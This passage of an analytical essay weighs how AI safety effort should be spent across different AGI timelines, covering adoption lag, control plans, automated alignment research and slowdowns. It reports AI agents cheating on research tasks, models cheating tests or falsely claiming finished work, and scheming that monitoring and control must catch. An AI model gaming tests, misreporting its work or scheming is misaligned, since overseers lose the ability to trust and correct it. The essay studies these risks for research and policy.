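Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour then helps most on the problem that will receive the least work. Let S be the safety problem if AI comes within 20 years, and L the problem if it comes 20 to 70 years from now. The relative value of an extra hour on each is

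v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is all the work it will ever receive. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
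| Total work received, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The median estimates multiply to 3.3, so an hour spent on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one spent on the later scenario, although the later one was far more likely. The result is very uncertain, since multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.1 and the highest gives 153.

The answer reverses if work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% today then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date, and an hour on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as an hour on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded that neither scenario deserved all the effort.

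The estimated probabilities are now out of date. If AI is equally likely to come soon or later and the other estimates are unchanged, the early scenario comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. The other estimates have probably changed too, since far more people now work on the early problem.

Neither model includes an adoption lag. Adding a moderate lag strengthens the case for working on early arrival dates. Suppose AI might arrive in 6 years or in 20, and researchers do the same amount of work every year. Without a lag, 3.3 times as much work gets done before the later date. If results take three years to adopt, only the first 3 or 17 years of research count, and the ratio rises to 5.7. A lag of six years or more removes the case for working on the earlier date, because nothing that researchers start today would be in use by then.

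Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, raises another objection, which is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize extreme power. Work aimed at the 2027 scenario would therefore need to reduce takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to match each point of reduction in the 2035 scenario.

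Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that donors probably don't. Money takes time to spend well, and it can grow. At 10–25% a year, the past growth rate of the effective altruism movement, resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight extra years. Saved money can also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which favours spending more now, counted the FTX Foundation among the important funders, but the company behind it collapsed in November 2022.

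### Methods that companies could use soon

People who expect AGI soon tend to favour methods that companies could use almost immediately. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn assumed no major research breakthroughs, only improved versions of existing tools.

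The plan's two minimum goals are to stop anyone from stealing the company's models and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up research is not successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. If the model's written reasoning is readable and honest, monitoring it should be the main defence. Otherwise the company should rely on "control", precautions that assume the model is hostile and limit the harm it can do. Hobbhahn thought readable reasoning was worth twice the cost in ordinary use and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.

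Visible reasoning has since become less reliable, which makes the plan's backup more important. Hobbhahn also complained in January 2025 that nobody had tried very hard to make simple probes of a model's activations work in practice. But Google was using them in Gemini a year later, so a neglected method can reach a product quickly.

This position is right if the lag is a few months and the danger is a year or two away. With a three-year lag, even methods that already work would arrive too late. Hobbhahn's own plan includes some security measures that take a few years to develop, so a company has to begin them before they seem urgent. If the danger is 15 years away, most methods built for today's models will probably stop working before anyone needs them.

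### The case for foundational research

Foundational research looks for general theories of how intelligent systems form goals and make decisions. Its defenders argue that methods built for current models may fail on more capable ones, when failure would do the most harm. For example, methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning become less useful as that reasoning becomes less visible. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that it is hard to check in advance whether a technique will keep working on smarter models, because no simple score measures this.

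People who favour near-term methods can reply that these methods just have to last until trustworthy AIs take over the research. This is true only if the first of these AIs find methods that also work on their successors, which is the point in dispute.

Human researchers would need a long time to develop a theory. If development took 15 years and adoption another 5, the theory would be in use around the end of 2046. Under the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, it would have roughly a two-thirds chance of arriving before AGI. Under the shortest forecasts, it would almost certainly arrive after AGI.

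In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that even hopelessly unfinished theories are useful, because people can give them to AI systems to complete. This would save little time. If AI works ten times as fast as people, two years of human work would save it about ten weeks. Nesov's stronger point is that people who have already studied a problem can tell the AI what to work on, and so rely less on its judgement.

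In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader objected that AI companies would have to choose to pursue a theory, so its supporters should work on their credibility as well as on the theory. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research. Some evidence now supports this last view. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

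Another reader guessed, without offering a calculation, that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed theory could mislead the AIs that inherit it. Even a sound theory would have to reach routine use in time to help. AI might finish the theory in months, but engineers would then have to turn it into a training method, and companies would have to adopt it. If those steps take three years and the danger is two years away, the theory will come too late.

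### Leaving most of the research to AI

If AI will soon do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, people might do more good by preparing to check and adopt its results. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is automating this research so that safety work can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that researchers would accomplish much more if AI did all the engineering, even if it never learned to judge which questions were worth asking.

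The 2026 evidence strongly supports using AI agents for alignment research on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

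Chen and colleagues compared AI agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a way to correct a known fault, such as deception. For all seven faults the researchers addressed, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test and improve their methods, while the researchers could not. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

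An early test suggests that this could work on a company's own models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for a partly trained version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to select the data, so the score may overstate how well it chose. The experiment also did not measure faults outside those ten.

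AI agents shortened the research time to days, but moving a method from experiment to product is still slow and difficult. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, where it improved results by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

Checking the results is a more serious problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI researchers could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a new model is safe, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

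- Developers cannot safely let a dangerous model loose to see what it does, so they have to judge it by indirect tests.
- People are often bad at judging what such tests prove, and AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.
- Copies of the same AI share training and data, so they may all make the same mistake.
- A developer that releases a dangerous model by mistake may not get a second chance.

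Shared mistakes can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but could be wrong one time in ten if they rest on the same faulty assumption. Leike suggests having AI repeat its most interesting results many times, which would catch accidental errors but not a faulty assumption that every copy shares.

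Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. That rate is low, and none of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues cite worse behaviour on harder tasks. Given impossible programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

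This evidence favours dividing the work between people and AI. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to run experiments well before it can take over conceptual work, which includes designing good tests. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, goes further, arguing that funders should stop paying for extra capacity to run experiments. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from brought no improvement. This is weak evidence against paying for human judgement, because people had already chosen the faults and the tests, which is much of the judgement Africa has in mind.

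People should therefore probably postpone large engineering projects that AI will soon do cheaply, unless they need the results now. They should work first on tests, on ways to catch errors that several AIs share, and on deciding what evidence would justify using a new method.

Whether AI can do safety research fast enough depends on how long the results take to adopt. Suppose capable AI researchers become available a year before a danger arrives and solve the problem in a month. The safeguard would arrive in time if adoption took six months, but if it took 18 months, the safeguard would be late even if the research were instant. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) raises the related worry that AI may become good enough at alignment research only after much of the available time has passed. Leaving the research to AI is a reasonable plan for faults that one company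 can measure and correct alone, but a poor one for safeguards that require new hardware or agreement between competitors.

### Working on the lag itself

Some people could do more good by helping companies adopt techniques than by inventing new ones. The benefit depends on the current lag between publication and adoption. Deliberative alignment took at most 16 months to reach a competitor. If such a technique worked for only two years after publication, a 16-month lag would leave the competitor with 8 months of protection, and halving the lag would double that to 16. If the lag were one month, removing it would add only 4% to the time protected.

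Shared tools are the most promising approach, judging by how quickly the auditing tool Petri reached xAI. Wen et al. and Chen et al. have both released their code. But if every company uses the same audit, they will all miss the same problems, so developers need several independent audits.

Researchers inside a company can shorten the maturation lag by adapting a method to the company's own models, as they did with RLHF. Outsiders need access to do comparable work. For example, Hobbhahn proposed searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming, which is straightforward, but only for a company that has the data. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to publish their detailed safety plans, with any secrets removed, so that outsiders could find the weaknesses.

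Standards take longer. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, suggests that developers agree on a list of the smaller skills a model would need before it could become dangerous, to know when to add safeguards. They could start in the Frontier Model Forum and later take the list to a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. An informal list could help within a year or so. Formal standards often take several years, so they are worth pursuing mainly if the danger is further off or if companies would otherwise never adopt the safeguards.

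For models that anyone can download, adopting safety techniques faster after release would achieve little. Gleave recommends work on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and on filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Work on shortening the lag is best suited to techniques that have strong evidence but are slow to reach other companies. It is a poor use of effort when there is nothing good to adopt. Faster adoption can also spread a mistake, as it did when doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients.

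### Gaining time by slowing AI development

Slowing AI development postpones the date when people need the safeguards. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gan describes newer proposals. The AI Futures Project would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research that outsiders can inspect, and would limit which models they may use for research. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, argues that companies should use the time gained from slower progress to do safety research.

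A slowdown has to delay the danger long enough for the safeguard to come into use. If a danger is three years away and a safeguard has a lead time of five years, the delay has to be two years, so a six-month pause is too short. Short pauses mainly help techniques that are nearly ready and that companies can adopt within months.

Companies must also keep adopting safeguards during the slowdown. They often introduce new training methods with new models, so a pause in releases could lengthen the lag and waste part of the time gained. In Gan's model, slower progress also prolongs exposure to each dangerous AI model, so a slowdown reduces total risk only if safety improves enough in the meantime.

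Delay has other disadvantages. Forethought expects that if advanced AI comes later, China will have more influence and there will be more years in which early AI could help someone cause a pandemic. But Forethought compares worlds in which AI arrives early or late for ordinary reasons. If AI comes late because progress is difficult, progress will probably stay slow afterwards and give institutions time to react. A deliberate pause might not have that benefit, since development could speed up again as soon as it ended. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at timing from the point of view of people alive today and sets aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future.

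Enforcement would be difficult too. Regulators can measure how much computing power a company uses, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and some work does both.

Hobbhahn's plan assumes that no company will wait longer than three months. In a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a reader replied that governments sometimes act suddenly, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If governments could enforce a two-year slowdown, researchers expecting AGI in 2027 would have reason to start projects that a three-month limit rules out.
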